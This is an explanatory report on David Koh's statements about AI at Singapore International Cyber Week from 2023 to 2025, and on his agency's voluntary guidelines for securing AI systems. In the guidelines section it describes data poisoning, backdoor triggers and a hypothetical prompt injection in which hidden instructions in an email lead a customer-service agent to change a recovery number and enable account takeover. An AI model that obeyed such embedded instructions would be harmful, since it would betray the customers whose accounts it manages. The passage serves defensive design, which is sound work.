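# David Koh on AI and Cybersecurity at Singapore International Cyber Week, 2023 to 2025

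## David Koh, Singapore International Cyber Week and the record of what he said

David Koh was Singapore's first Commissioner of Cybersecurity and headed the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) from its founding in April 2015 until he retired on 1 July 2026. Every October CSA holds Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW), a conference of governments, companies and researchers. On artificial intelligence, Koh began at the 2023 conference with the point that it serves attackers as well as defenders. Over the next two years he added the related points that good security lets a country adopt new technology faster, that government should issue guidance early and correct it with industry's help, and that no state or company can manage the risks alone.

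Ministers, rather than Koh, usually made the main speeches and announced most of the policies that his agency, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), had worked on. In 2023, for example, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat announced that CSA would partner with Microsoft and Google. CSA's *Eighth Edition of Singapore International Cyber Week Concludes Successfully* (2023) includes only two sentences from Koh, beginning with "Cyber defence is a team effort."

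Two kinds of AI come up over the three years. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request, was the new subject in 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agentic AI plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. By the 2025 conference, CSA was asking the public to comment on draft guidance for securing it.

### Koh's offices

Koh came to cybersecurity from the Singapore Armed Forces and the Ministry of Defence, where his posts included Chief Signals Officer, Director of Military Security, Deputy Secretary (Technology) and Defence Cyber Chief, according to his *Speaker* biography from Singapore International Cyber Week. He then built up CSA, which writes national cybersecurity strategy, enforces the cybersecurity law, runs operations, supports research and local industry, teaches the public about online threats and deals with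 counterparts abroad.

The Commissioner's post, which he held from 2018, carries a separate legal power to investigate cyber threats and incidents so that an attack does not interrupt essential services. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, passed the same year, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend, to meet security standards and report serious incidents. A 2024 amendment extended the Act to key digital services and to outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services (Lee, 2026, *Singapore cybersecurity chief David Koh retires*).

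Koh also held two posts in the ministry that oversees CSA. He was its Chief Quantum Advisor, a role he took on in August 2025, and its head of digital security and technology, a job he started in January 2022 and gave up in May 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026) credits him with developing the country's approach to AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack, tampering and data theft. It is a farewell notice and credits him personally with much of the agency's work. It also names the two crises he managed: the 2018 breach at the health group SingHealth, in which hackers stole 1.5 million patients' personal data, and the espionage group UNC3886's campaign against Singapore's critical infrastructure.

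### The conference

Koh started SICW in 2016. The government side of the week opens with the SICW Summit, a closed-door gala dinner for invited guests. An opening ceremony and a morning of panels follow the next day, and ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) hold their annual cybersecurity meeting during the week. The commercial side is GovWare, a trade conference and exhibition that was in its 31st year in 2023. The events company Image Engine runs it with CSA's support, and it had over 300 exhibitors in 2024.

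CSA counted more than 12,000 delegates from 80 countries in 2023 and expected about the same number in 2024. *GovWare 2024 underscores need to prioritise trust and security* (Roy Choudhury, 2024) put GovWare's attendance that year at more than 13,000, from over 90 countries and regions. In 2025, Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, welcomed 13,000 people on the opening night, and *SICW 2025 Shapes the Next Era of Cybersecurity* (Singapore International Cyber Week, 2025) put the final count at over 14,000. These are all the organisers' own figures, and most attendees did not come for diplomacy.

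The diplomats who attend are an unusual mix. Speakers at the 2024 opening plenary included the United States' National Cyber Director, a deputy director-general of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the head of information security at Russia's foreign ministry and a Ukrainian deputy foreign minister.

None of the Singapore International Cyber Week themes from 2023 to 2025 mentions AI. The theme was "Building Trust and Security in the Emerging Digital Order" in 2023, "Trust and Security in the Digital Era" in 2024, and "Shaping the Next Era of Global Cybersecurity" in 2025, the tenth edition.

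### Where Koh appeared

| Date | Occasion | Koh's part | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | SICW Summit | Moderated questions and answers with Izumi Nakamitsu of the United Nations | Programme, photograph |
| 17 October 2023 | GovWare's daily newspaper | Signed welcome message | Full text |
| 17 October 2023 | Opening plenary | Moderated "Death of Multilateralism?" | Programme; a press report that does not quote him |
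| After SICW 2023 | CSA press release | Quotation on big technology companies | Two sentences |
| October 2024 | GovWare | Welcome message | Press-release paraphrase, closing lines |
| 14 October 2024 | SICW Summit | Moderator | Programme |
| 15 October 2024 | Opening ceremony | Speaker | Programme |
| 15 October 2024 | Opening plenary | Moderated "Regulating the Tech Industry: Too Little, Too Late?" | Programme |
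| During SICW 2024 | Media briefing | Answered reporters | Press report, part quotation and part paraphrase |
| 20 October 2025 | SICW Summit | Speaker, with Josephine Teo and Michelle McGuinness | Programme |
| 21 October 2025 | Opening ceremony | Speaker | Programme |
| 23 October 2025 | Diplomacy panels | Moderated "Making Consensus Work", on the UN | Programme, photograph |
| 23 October 2025 | Breakfast with Southeast Asian media | Interview | Press report with quotations |
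| During SICW 2025 | Techsauce, a Thai technology outlet | Interview | Quotations mixed with paraphrase |

The 2023 welcome message is the best document in the table because GovWare's *Show Daily* (2023) printed it in full, with Koh's name and both his titles. Its first two paragraphs are about generative AI. A welcome message is a minor document, and his staff may well have drafted it, but he signed the text.

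The evening before, at the Summit, he had questioned Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, after her keynote. No transcript of that conversation seems to be public. The next morning he moderated a plenary with officials from Fiji, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The session drew press coverage, but Thian (2023), in *Interoperability and rule of law to underline government strategies*, quoted ministers and panellists and not Koh. Moderators usually go unquoted, and Koh moderated often. The titles and descriptions of his panels are poor evidence of his views because they were written to provoke discussion.

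SICW 2023 included a session on this subject, "AI Revolution – Reshaping Cybersecurity in the Era of Generative AI", on 18 October. Koh was not on it, so none of its remarks are his, although it took place at his agency's conference. Singapore International Cyber Week's *High-Level Panel* (2023) lists Lindy Cameron, then head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as the speaker. The panellists were an Australian ambassador, a White House official and executives from the companies Resaro and watchTowr. Gaurav Keerthi of the Singaporean security company Ensign InfoSecurity moderated.

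There is little record of what Koh said in 2024. Most of what is known about his welcome message comes secondhand from a GovWare press release carried by Cybersecurity Asia. According to the release, Koh stressed trust and security in a fragmented digital landscape, and collaboration among policymakers, industry and academics. Roy Choudhury's article describes the message in nearly the same words, so the two reports are treated here as one source. GovWare's post-show report includes a message signed by Koh that ends by praising the partnership between GovWare and CSA.

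A record of the panel on regulating the technology industry would be far more useful. Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 SICW Opening Ceremony and High-Level Panels* (2024) lists Koh as chair, with an Indian minister of state, the Philippines' technology secretary, Russia's Artur Lyukmanov and the founder of a device-security company as panellists. Their topics were gaps in regulation and the balance between security and innovation, but the document does not include what any of them said.

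Solano (2024) reported on the media briefing for the Philippine outlet PhilSTAR Tech, in *Cybersecurity is an enabler to the benefits of emerging technologies*. Koh urged ASEAN countries to treat cybersecurity as the way to get the benefits of technology, and compared it to the brakes that let a car go fast. Solano quotes only two fragments of the comparison, "drive fast" and "good brakes", and the rest of the sentence is Solano's wording. The article does not mention AI, so applying the comparison to AI is an inference, though a natural one.

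There is more to read from 2025. Solano (2025), in *In divided times, cybersecurity becomes the common language*, covered Koh's breakfast with Southeast Asian journalists on the last day. Techsauce's *Singapore's Cyber Strategy* (2025) presents an exclusive conversation with him. Yet in both, Koh compares the conference to a buffet, says that few other places put China, Russia, the United States and the European Union in one room, and warns about avoiding difficult conversations. The wording differs slightly. In Solano's version, those who avoid such conversations will face "more difficult consequences", and in Techsauce's, "even more difficult consequences". Either Koh repeated himself or both outlets were at the same session, and in either case the quotations may not be his exact words.

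Techsauce also doesn't always separate Koh's opinions from its own prose. Koh said at the breakfast that SICW was "globally number one or number two in the world", and the Techsauce article states the ranking as fact. Its closing passage, which describes cybersecurity as an "invisible architecture of trust", has no quotation marks and is the interviewer's writing. The interview is still the fullest account of how Koh thought government should handle fast-moving technology, including AI, and its direct quotations are usable with that caution.

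### What is missing

The most obvious gap in the record is the opening ceremony of 21 October 2025. Singapore International Cyber Week's *SICW Opening Ceremony* (2025) lists Koh as a speaker, but no text, transcript or recording of his remarks seems to be public. The home affairs ministry published that morning's address by K. Shanmugam, the Coordinating Minister for National Security, and the UN published Nakamitsu's *Opening plenary keynote remarks at the Singapore International Cyber Week* (2025). Both speakers greet Koh by title in their opening lines.

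Koh probably said little of substance. The whole ceremony had twenty minutes, and Shanmugam's keynote must have filled most of them. The programme for the 2026 ceremony lists the CSA chief executive's slot as "Welcome Remarks", which is likely what Koh gave too. CSA has published his speeches from other occasions, including his address to Cybersecurity Innovation Day in November 2024 and his speech at the agency's tenth-anniversary dinner in July 2025, so it would be odd for it to leave out a major statement on AI at its own flagship event.

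No text of Koh's remarks has surfaced either for the 2024 opening ceremony, where he was on the programme with Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean, or for any of the three Summits. At the 2025 dinner he was billed alongside Josephine Teo, whose welcome address is public, and Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator. Singapore International Cyber Week's *SICW Summit* (2025) lists Koh and McGuinness only as speakers. Their session may have been a fireside chat, like his with Nakamitsu two years earlier, but no account of what they said has surfaced. The dinners were closed to the public, so these texts may never appear.

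### Retirement

The ministry announced Koh's retirement on 17 June 2026. He was 61 and had spent 42 years in public service. Gwenda Fong succeeded him in both offices on 1 July. She had worked at the agency from 2017 to 2022, when she helped draft the Cybersecurity Act and the 2021 update of the national strategy. She had also been on stage with Koh at the 2023 SICW plenary, where, as a deputy secretary in the ministry, she moderated the panel on governments and big technology companies.

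Koh joined the National University of Singapore's School of Computing on 1 August 2026 to advise on strategy, teaching and research in AI and cybersecurity. His title is Honorary Professor in one version of the school's notice and Professor of Practice in another version with the same date.

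## AI as a tool for attackers and defenders

Koh's clearest statement about AI at the conference is the welcome message he signed in GovWare's newspaper in October 2023. He wrote that businesses and governments were quickly adopting generative AI to improve customer and citizen support. He added that many cybersecurity experts had warned that attackers could use it for malicious cyber activities, deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people) and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Koh called such technologies "double-edged, as with digitalisation", and concluded that people should be optimistic about the opportunities and prepared to reduce the risks.

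Koh argues that criminals and everyone else can use the same AI tools, but the benefits are worth having, so a country should manage the risks instead of refusing the technology. The comparison with digitalisation supports this, since few people would give up online banking because thieves also use the internet. Koh could have added that refusal wouldn't work, because criminals abroad will use AI whatever Singapore's companies decide. A country that refused it would lose the benefits and still face most of the risk.

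Koh's argument lacks a reason to think that defenders can keep up. Nearly every useful tool is "double-edged", and the term leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and how fast. If attackers gained much more, or gained it a year earlier, a reader could accept everything Koh wrote and still want to hold back the riskiest systems until defences caught up.

### Which side gains more

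The 2023 message does not mention using AI to defend networks, but the organisers of the next day's AI panel did. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *2023 High-Level Panel*, generative AI helps defenders interpret information and make decisions, but it also makes it easier for attackers to generate exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. These gains are hard to weigh against each other because defenders get better at a job they already do, while the pool of attackers grows to include people who could not have written an exploit before. A bank with a good security team might end up safer, while a small firm with no team might be more exposed.

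In *AI and Cybersecurity*, Lo reports that Phil Venables, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, told a panel at SICW 2024 that AI could raise defenders' productivity tenfold by finding vulnerabilities and decoding malware automatically. Venables said it could also "turn the tables" by making attacks more expensive to carry out. James Allen of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton replied that AI was changing the speed, scale and stealth of attacks, and that defenders who believed they were still coping had become complacent. He added that AI would not fix a badly organised security operation or an untrained staff. Both men work for companies that sell security services, and Lo's account gives no measurement to support Venables's tenfold figure. Koh was not on the panel. Lo quotes one sentence from his remarks at that year's opening ceremony, but it is about the conference as a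 place where trust can form.

Outside the conference, Koh discussed the balance between attackers and defenders in his foreword to *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023*, CSA's annual threat report, published in July 2024. He wrote that attacks in general were getting more severe, that "the bad guys appear to have the upper hand," and that AI had "turbocharged" phishing campaigns. He also saw "great promise" for defenders in using AI to spot abnormal behaviour and analyse large volumes of logs, which would let analysts respond faster. He said CSA was reviewing how to use it in national defence.

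The same report has some evidence that the prospect was real. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity described a system that learns to recognise suspicious patterns in internet traffic. In September 2023 it flagged a burst of calls from one client's network to three domains that were on no blacklist, and investigators found a compromised machine on the guest Wi-Fi. The client already had many conventional tools running. However, Ensign chose which successes to describe, and the system used pattern-detecting machine learning, which long predates ChatGPT. Ensign's generative tool, which turned analysts' plain-language questions into search queries, was still an experiment, and the company called its benefits a hypothesis.

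Attackers were already profiting from generative AI. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost HK$200 million (about S$34 million) after an employee joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were deepfakes. Even so, CSA judged at the time that ordinary precautions, such as multifactor authentication and limits on each user's access, could mitigate AI-powered attacks "to a large extent".

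### How much phishing does AI write?

CSA has tried to measure attackers' use of AI in phishing. It ran a sample of phishing emails reported in 2023 through AI-detection tools and found that about 13% probably contained AI-generated text. The Star's *13% of phishing scams analysed likely to be AI-generated* reports that this was at least five emails out of only 40. Even if CSA had drawn the 40 at random, the true share could have been from about 5% to 26%.

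The detection tools add their own error, and CSA acknowledged that probably none of them can identify AI-written emails with certainty. The signs it described were good grammar, better flow and fewer gaps in logic, which a careful human scammer can also produce. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people report the phishing they notice and are least likely to notice the most convincing emails.

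Over the same year, reported phishing fell by 52%, from 8,500 cases to about 4,100. CSA's *Fall in Phishing, Infected Infrastructure and Website Defacement Incidents Reported to CSA* (2024) contrasted this with a sharp rise worldwide, which the agency thought generative AI had probably fuelled. The local fall doesn't refute that, because CSA counts only reported cases and believes most attempts go unreported. Phishing sites were also getting harder to spot for reasons that had little to do with AI. More than half of the reported links used the encrypted HTTPS protocol, up from 9% a year earlier.

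| Year | Phishing attempts reported to CSA | Sampled emails with probable AI content |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,500 | – |
| 2023 | 4,100 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 12% |
| 2025 | 4,800 | – |

The 2024 row comes from Clyde & Co's *CSA's Singapore Cyber Landscape 2024/2025 Report* (2025). The 2025 count comes from CSA's *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026), the press release for the latest annual report, which gives no AI share for 2025. The difference between 13% and 12% is too small to be meaningful if the two samples were close in size. The counts fell, rose and fell again over three years in which AI improved greatly, so they are a poor guide to how much AI helps criminals.

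Koh told Techsauce at Singapore International Cyber Week 2025 that Singapore had lost over S$3 billion to scams in three years, and that most were "self-inflicted", meaning that the victims made the transfers or gave up access themselves. AI that can write persuasively is useful for this kind of crime. But Koh did not connect the losses to AI in the interview, and the total includes a lot of conventional fraud.

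### The ransomware comparison

In the same interview, Koh talked about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to Techsauce's paraphrase, he recalled that a few years earlier officials had regarded it as a nuisance or a crime for the police to handle. Governments began to treat it as a threat to national infrastructure after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. After that, Koh said, "one of the top three topics was ransomware" in every meeting with his foreign counterparts.

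Techsauce then says, in the interviewer's words, that this experience shaped his view of generative AI and quantum computing. The quotations that follow are about quantum computing, and none of them applies the ransomware story to AI. Koh had, however, discussed ransomware and AI together in the 2024 foreword, where he traced ransomware's growth from small businesses to whole states and then introduced AI as the next new threat. The comparison between them is therefore a fair guess at his thinking.

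The comparison with ransomware is still useful. Singapore's recorded ransomware cases rose only modestly, from 132 in both 2022 and 2023 to 159 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, but governments made ransomware a higher priority because of who the victims were. If AI follows the same course, annual counts of phishing emails will give little warning, and one attack on a hospital or a power grid could change policy in a week, though Koh did not wait for one.

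### The 2026 letter to boards

Koh made his strongest statements on AI in his last months in office, outside SICW. Computer Weekly's *CSA: Take AI cyber threats to the boardroom* reported his May 2026 open letter to the boards and chief executives of the companies that own Singapore's critical information infrastructure. He wrote that frontier AI, the most capable models available, had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in the previous month, and that it was advancing so fast that the assumptions behind the companies' controls and incident plans "may no longer be valid".

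The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to vetted defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Koh wrote that it had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulation of a break-in to a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI had rated its widely available GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity capability, one level below the top of its scale.

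Anthropic's restriction is an awkward case for the 2023 argument. The company temporarily withheld a double-edged technology from most people so that defenders could use it first. That goes well beyond letting everybody have the tool and managing the consequences, though it stops short of refusal. The restriction also left Singapore dependent on others. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state in the digital ministry, told Parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials judged the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and contacts with the major AI laboratories. Koh's warning was based on the same secondhand evidence.

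Tan was also calmer than Koh. He described the threat as "a continuum rather than a step change" and expected open-source models to reach similar abilities within months. He said nobody had yet seen AI agents run a whole attack campaign by themselves, but he thought they eventually would. The two officials may have disagreed less than it seems. Even steady gains in capability can make a company's patching schedule too slow, and Tan himself warned that flaws which once took weeks to find now took hours or minutes. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites the British institute's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight.

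Koh asked each board to commission a formal review of the company's own use of AI, its dependence on outside suppliers, the speed of its patching and incident response, and AI-enabled threats to its office networks and to the operational technology that runs physical equipment. Where a review found a serious gap, the board had to fix it or explicitly accept the risk. Most of this is familiar security work, but it has to be done faster and directors are answerable for it.

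In an earlier letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) had warned British business leaders on 15 April that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. The British government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. Koh went further and questioned whether existing plans would be adequate, whereas his own agency had found ordinary precautions largely sufficient in 2024.

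On 30 June, the day before he retired, Koh summarized the advice in the agency's press release as "lock down, find first, and fix fast." Defenders should harden systems, find flaws before attackers exploit them and fix them quickly, and do this continuously rather than in occasional checks. This addresses the problem of speed better than anything in the 2023 message, but it still depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attackers' and enough staff to install fixes as fast as the AI finds flaws.

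CNA published Koh's first exclusive interview after retirement on 27 July 2026, under the headline *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before*. A headline writer chose the wording, but the idea matches the letter. Koh no longer spoke for the government by then. His Singapore International Cyber Week biography now lists him as deputy chairman of Ensign, whose AI detection system CSA had featured in 2024, and as a senior adviser to the state investment company Temasek. The Ensign post is relevant context for what he says about AI and defence from now on.

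### Singapore's response by October 2026

On 27 August, more than 100 technology and security firms, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, similarly warned of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put hospitals and water plants at severe risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn* reported that the signatories, many of which sell AI tools, wanted defenders to have access to such tools.

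Singapore had begun to adjust before then. In March, CSA piloted a national exercise that simulated AI-enabled scam calls from people posing as government officials, so the public could practise recognising them. It also planned to review the national cybersecurity strategy and master plan that year in response to AI-enabled threats (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Ministers made the announcements at SICW in October 2026, the first conference after Koh's retirement. Josephine Teo outlined measures to strengthen scam detection. Tan announced a CSA handbook on the secure use of AI coding assistants, which help programmers work faster but can also lead them to make mistakes faster. He stressed that security staff would need professional judgement as AI changed their work. According to the summaries in CSA's *Speeches*, Teo also told an international ransomware summit on 16 October that criminals were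 using AI to speed up their attacks. Techsauce had linked AI and ransomware a year earlier in its coverage of Koh.

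## Trusted and secure AI: Koh's case and the guidelines his agency issued

Attackers can use AI in their attacks, and they can also attack the AI that other people use. They might corrupt the data used to train a bank's fraud detector, or word a message so that a chatbot reveals another customer's details. AI security means preventing such attacks. AI safety covers harm from any cause, including harm from a system that nobody attacked. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, that is a safety failure, even if the only cause is poor training by its developers. It is also a security failure if the chatbot does so because an intruder altered its training data.

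CSA's advice to organisations that use AI, *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024), covers only security and excludes AI safety, fairness and transparency. It also excludes AI-enabled malware, disinformation and deepfake scams, so it does not address most of the dangers Koh had in mind in 2023 when he called AI double-edged. This limited scope is easy to miss. In the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the entry *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2026) is tagged "AI Safety", although its description correctly says safety is out of scope.

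Singapore covers AI safety in a separate document, the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. In the *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel on AI* (2024), the senior minister of state listed that framework as the country's safety work and CSA's guidelines as its security work. The division makes sense for an agency of cybersecurity specialists, but a company that uses AI needs both safety and security, because a customer whose account an AI system wrongly closes has the same problem whether or not there was an attacker.

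### Brakes on a car

Koh argued in 2024 that security lets a country use more technology. According to Solano, Koh told reporters at SICW that cybersecurity opens the way to educational, social and economic opportunities. Without it, he said, ASEAN's 650 million people would be connected to "all the scams, all the malicious crime". He compared cybersecurity to a car's brakes at the same briefing.

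The full quotation, "If you want to drive fast, you need good brakes," comes from a different event. Koh said it on the sidelines of the Global Anti-Scam Summit Asia on 22 October 2024, five days after SICW ended (Wong, 2024, *If you want a secure computer, leave it in the box*). He was talking about digitalisation, not AI.

Puthucheary did apply the idea to AI, in a speech at SICW on 16 October. He said that if people "had to worry constantly about such risks, it would be difficult" for anyone to adopt AI, and he called secure and trustworthy AI a necessary condition for adoption. But he also said that adoption was accelerating around the world, even in critical infrastructure in some countries, while AI security was still "relatively nascent". Evidently, people can adopt AI before it is secure, at least for a while.

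The argument is stronger for riskier uses of AI. A company may let a chatbot draft emails with little assurance that it is secure, but refuse to let it approve loans. April Chin, co-chief executive of Resaro, told a SICW 2025 panel that organisations struggled to move AI agents from trials into full use because they got stuck on validation and trust. Resaro sells AI testing, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the pattern she described is what we would expect if Koh is right.

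The headline of Wong's article also comes from the anti-scam summit, not SICW. Koh said that a computer left in its box is secure but has "zero usability". He accepted that extra checks reduce convenience and that companies might worry about losing impatient customers. He still thought they should treat security as a competitive advantage. So he did not want as much security as possible, but the brakes comparison does not specify how much is enough.

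The comparison with brakes also fails in a way that matters more for policy. The law requires cars to have working brakes, and inspectors test them. CSA describes its AI guidelines as "not mandatory", and a company can ignore them without penalty. A driver with bad brakes risks being hurt, whereas much of the harm from a company's insecure AI system can fall on its customers. Bad brakes are also easier to notice. In what CSA's glossary calls a backdoor attack, someone alters a model during training so that it misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, and the owner may see nothing wrong until then.

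Koh's welcome message for GovWare 2024 made a similar case in terms of trust. Cybersecurity Asia's *GovWare 2024, Singapore International Cyber Week Unite 13K+ Global Cyber Leaders* (2024) includes a hope for a world "where innovation and security coexist, where trust underpins our digital interactions". Roy Choudhury attributes this hope to Koh but does not put the words in quotation marks. Koh had written in GovWare's *Show Daily* in 2023 that cybersecurity would be "critical to building trust", and Tech Edition (2025) paraphrased him at GovWare 2025 as saying that digital trust was under increasing strain. "Trust" was in the conference's theme in both 2023 and 2024, so its use in a welcome message was to be expected.

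People's trust in a system can also differ from how secure it is. Many scam victims lose their money because they trusted someone too readily. A government should want people to trust AI systems that deserve it and be wary of the rest, so people need some way to tell them apart.

### The guidelines of 2024

Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean announced the guidelines, which are voluntary, at the SICW opening ceremony on 15 October 2024. In *SM Teo Chee Hean at the SICW 2024 Opening Ceremony* (2024), he first said that many countries had regulated the internet belatedly and were "simply playing catch up". "We should not repeat these mistakes" with new technologies, he added.

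Koh moderated a panel on regulating the technology industry later that morning. The programme, Singapore International Cyber Week's *High–Level Panels* (2024), described traditional regulation as "often too little too late" and asked whether the current approach was "too much or too little". This is the organisers' wording, so it does not show whether Koh wanted binding rules for AI.

CSA had consulted the public on a draft from 31 July to 15 September 2024. According to CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the agency received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, and used them to make the advice clearer and bring it closer to international standards. It published the final version a month after the consultation closed. It could move that fast partly because it drew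 on existing work, including British-American guidelines that Singapore had co-signed in 2023 and public catalogues of known attacks on AI.

CSA's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) consists of two documents. The Guidelines contain principles that CSA hopes will last. The Companion Guide collects specific protective measures from industry and academia, and CSA calls it neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The agency promised in the publication to maintain both as "living resources".

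Some of the threats the guidelines cover are familiar, because AI is software. Attackers can break into the computers it runs on, or flood a cloud service with traffic until nobody can use it. In a supply-chain attack, they tamper with something a company gets from outside. For example, a model the company downloads may have malware hidden in its parameters, the numbers set during training.

Adversarial machine learning, a newer group of threats, targets the way a model learns and responds:

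- **Data poisoning:** the attacker puts false or malicious examples into the training data.
- **Evasion:** the attacker crafts an input that a finished model will misread, such as a fraudulent payment made to look normal.
- **Inference:** the attacker probes the model to expose sensitive information.
- **Extraction:** the attacker asks the model enough questions to build a working copy of it.

CSA advises owners of AI systems to begin with a risk assessment. They identify the risks to the system, rank them by severity and available resources, choose protective measures, and decide whether they can accept the risk that remains. CSA suggests doing this more often than for ordinary software, because an AI system learns its behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules. The weakness of this approach is that the owner judges how large the risk is and how much of it to accept, even when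 the risk falls on other people.

### A customer-service agent

CSA divides an AI system's life into five stages and gives advice for each. The right-hand column below applies that advice to a hypothetical phone company that wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and change their account records. That column is an illustration, not CSA's text.

| Stage | CSA's advice | What the phone company might do |
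|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Train everyone from developers to senior leaders; assess the risks | Decide which parts of a customer's record the agent really needs to change |
| Development | Check suppliers; weigh security when choosing a model; protect data, prompts and logs | Find out where the model came from; keep real customer records out of the test system |
| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure; plan for incidents; test before release | Send the agent hostile emails before launch; name the person who can switch it off |
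| Operations and maintenance | Monitor inputs and outputs; manage the risks of updates; let users report flaws | Log every email and every change; investigate a sudden run of new addresses |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely | Delete the stored emails and cancel the agent's logins |

Most of this would apply equally to a chatbot that only answers questions. The phone company's agent can also take actions, and CSA wrote a supplement for systems of this kind. Josephine Teo announced the draft at SICW on 22 October 2025, calling it an invitation to governments, researchers and companies to "help shape a global reference for securing agentic AI", as Roy Choudhury (2025) reported in *Agentic AI, quantum represent extraordinary moment in tech*.

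The addendum starts with what the agent can do. The agency explained in *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI System* (2025) that owners can map the steps in the agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness, then choose controls for the risks they find. The addendum includes worked cases with different degrees of autonomy: coding assistants, automated systems for signing up new clients, and fraud detection.

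In the phone company's map, an email arrives, the agent reads it and looks up the customer, decides what to do, changes the record and sends a reply. The first step is a risk because anybody can send an email. An attacker could pose as a customer and ask for a new recovery phone number, or could hide instructions to the AI in the message. Security researchers call the second attack prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the customer's email as text, and may follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's.

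If the trick worked, this agent would change the phone number, and the attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, whereas a chatbot might send a silly reply. The danger arises because the agent both reads strangers' messages and can change records. A checklist that covered the email system and the customer database separately could miss this, which is the best reason for mapping the whole workflow.

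The company can also use the map to decide where to limit the agent. For example, it could let the agent update a postal address but require an employee to call the customer on the old recovery number before approving a new one. The account system should enforce that rule, because an attacker who can fool the model can also get it to break a rule that exists only in its instructions.

Speakers on SICW's 2025 agentic AI panel recommended similar measures. He Ruimin, the digital ministry's chief AI officer, compared an agent to an energetic but unpredictable intern whose permissions an employer should set carefully. Royal Hansen of Google suggested human oversight and a log of the agent's activities. These measures have the drawback Koh described at the anti-scam summit. Each approval uses up some of the time the agent saved, and an employee who must approve hundreds of changes a day will probably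 stop reading them.

The final version, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026, the day the ministry announced Koh's retirement. The page's summary line still includes the words "for public consultation", but according to the text below it, the consultation ended on 31 December 2025. CSA thanks the contributors there but does not explain what their comments changed. At SICW in October 2026, Tan Kiat How announced a handbook on AI coding assistants, which covers one of the addendum's worked cases.

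### Publishing before the answers are known

Koh defended this way of working in his SICW 2025 interview with Techsauce. "The government doesn't move fast, and neither does legislation," he said. The interviewer explained that CSA therefore publishes early guidance on technologies such as AI and quantum computing for public comment. "We admit that we don't have all the answers," Koh said, adding that the agency offers what is "likely the right answer" and asks for feedback.

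This is a good argument for publishing early. Companies that build AI agents and test them against attacks often learn of a weakness before a government does, and a draft can be useful before it is final. The phone company could have started mapping its agent's workflow in October 2025, nearly eight months before the final version came out, and a statute would probably have taken even longer.

In the same interview, Koh spoke of a "first-mover disadvantage" in quantum encryption, where an organisation that buys too early may choose the wrong technology and have to start again. That risk was not a reason to delay guidance, and CSA also published drafts on quantum security at SICW 2025. Guidance is easier to revise than equipment is to replace, although a company that has built its controls around a draft will have to rework some of them if the final version is different.

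A consultation is more useful when a wide range of people respond. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore commented on the agentic AI draft in a letter to Koh, *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). The security company CrowdStrike "strongly" supported CSA's decision to address agents' specific risks in its *Request for Comment Response* (2025). CrowdStrike sells security products, so official advice to secure AI agents is good for its business. CSA's description of the 28 responses in 2024 lists no consumer groups either, and the phone company's customers, whose accounts are at stake, had the least say.

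### Do companies follow the guidelines?

Companies may ignore the finished advice even though the agency asked for feedback on it. Those that already take security seriously are the most likely to read a voluntary guide, and a small firm rushing to launch a chatbot may never open it.

There seems to be no public survey of how many companies use CSA's guidelines. There is some evidence that other governments have noticed them. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists them as a reference, and the OECD catalogue records them as active, although a national contact point submitted that entry. Neither shows that a company in Singapore has changed how it builds or buys AI. A survey asking firms whether they had assessed the risks of their AI systems, and what they changed afterwards, would be much better evidence.

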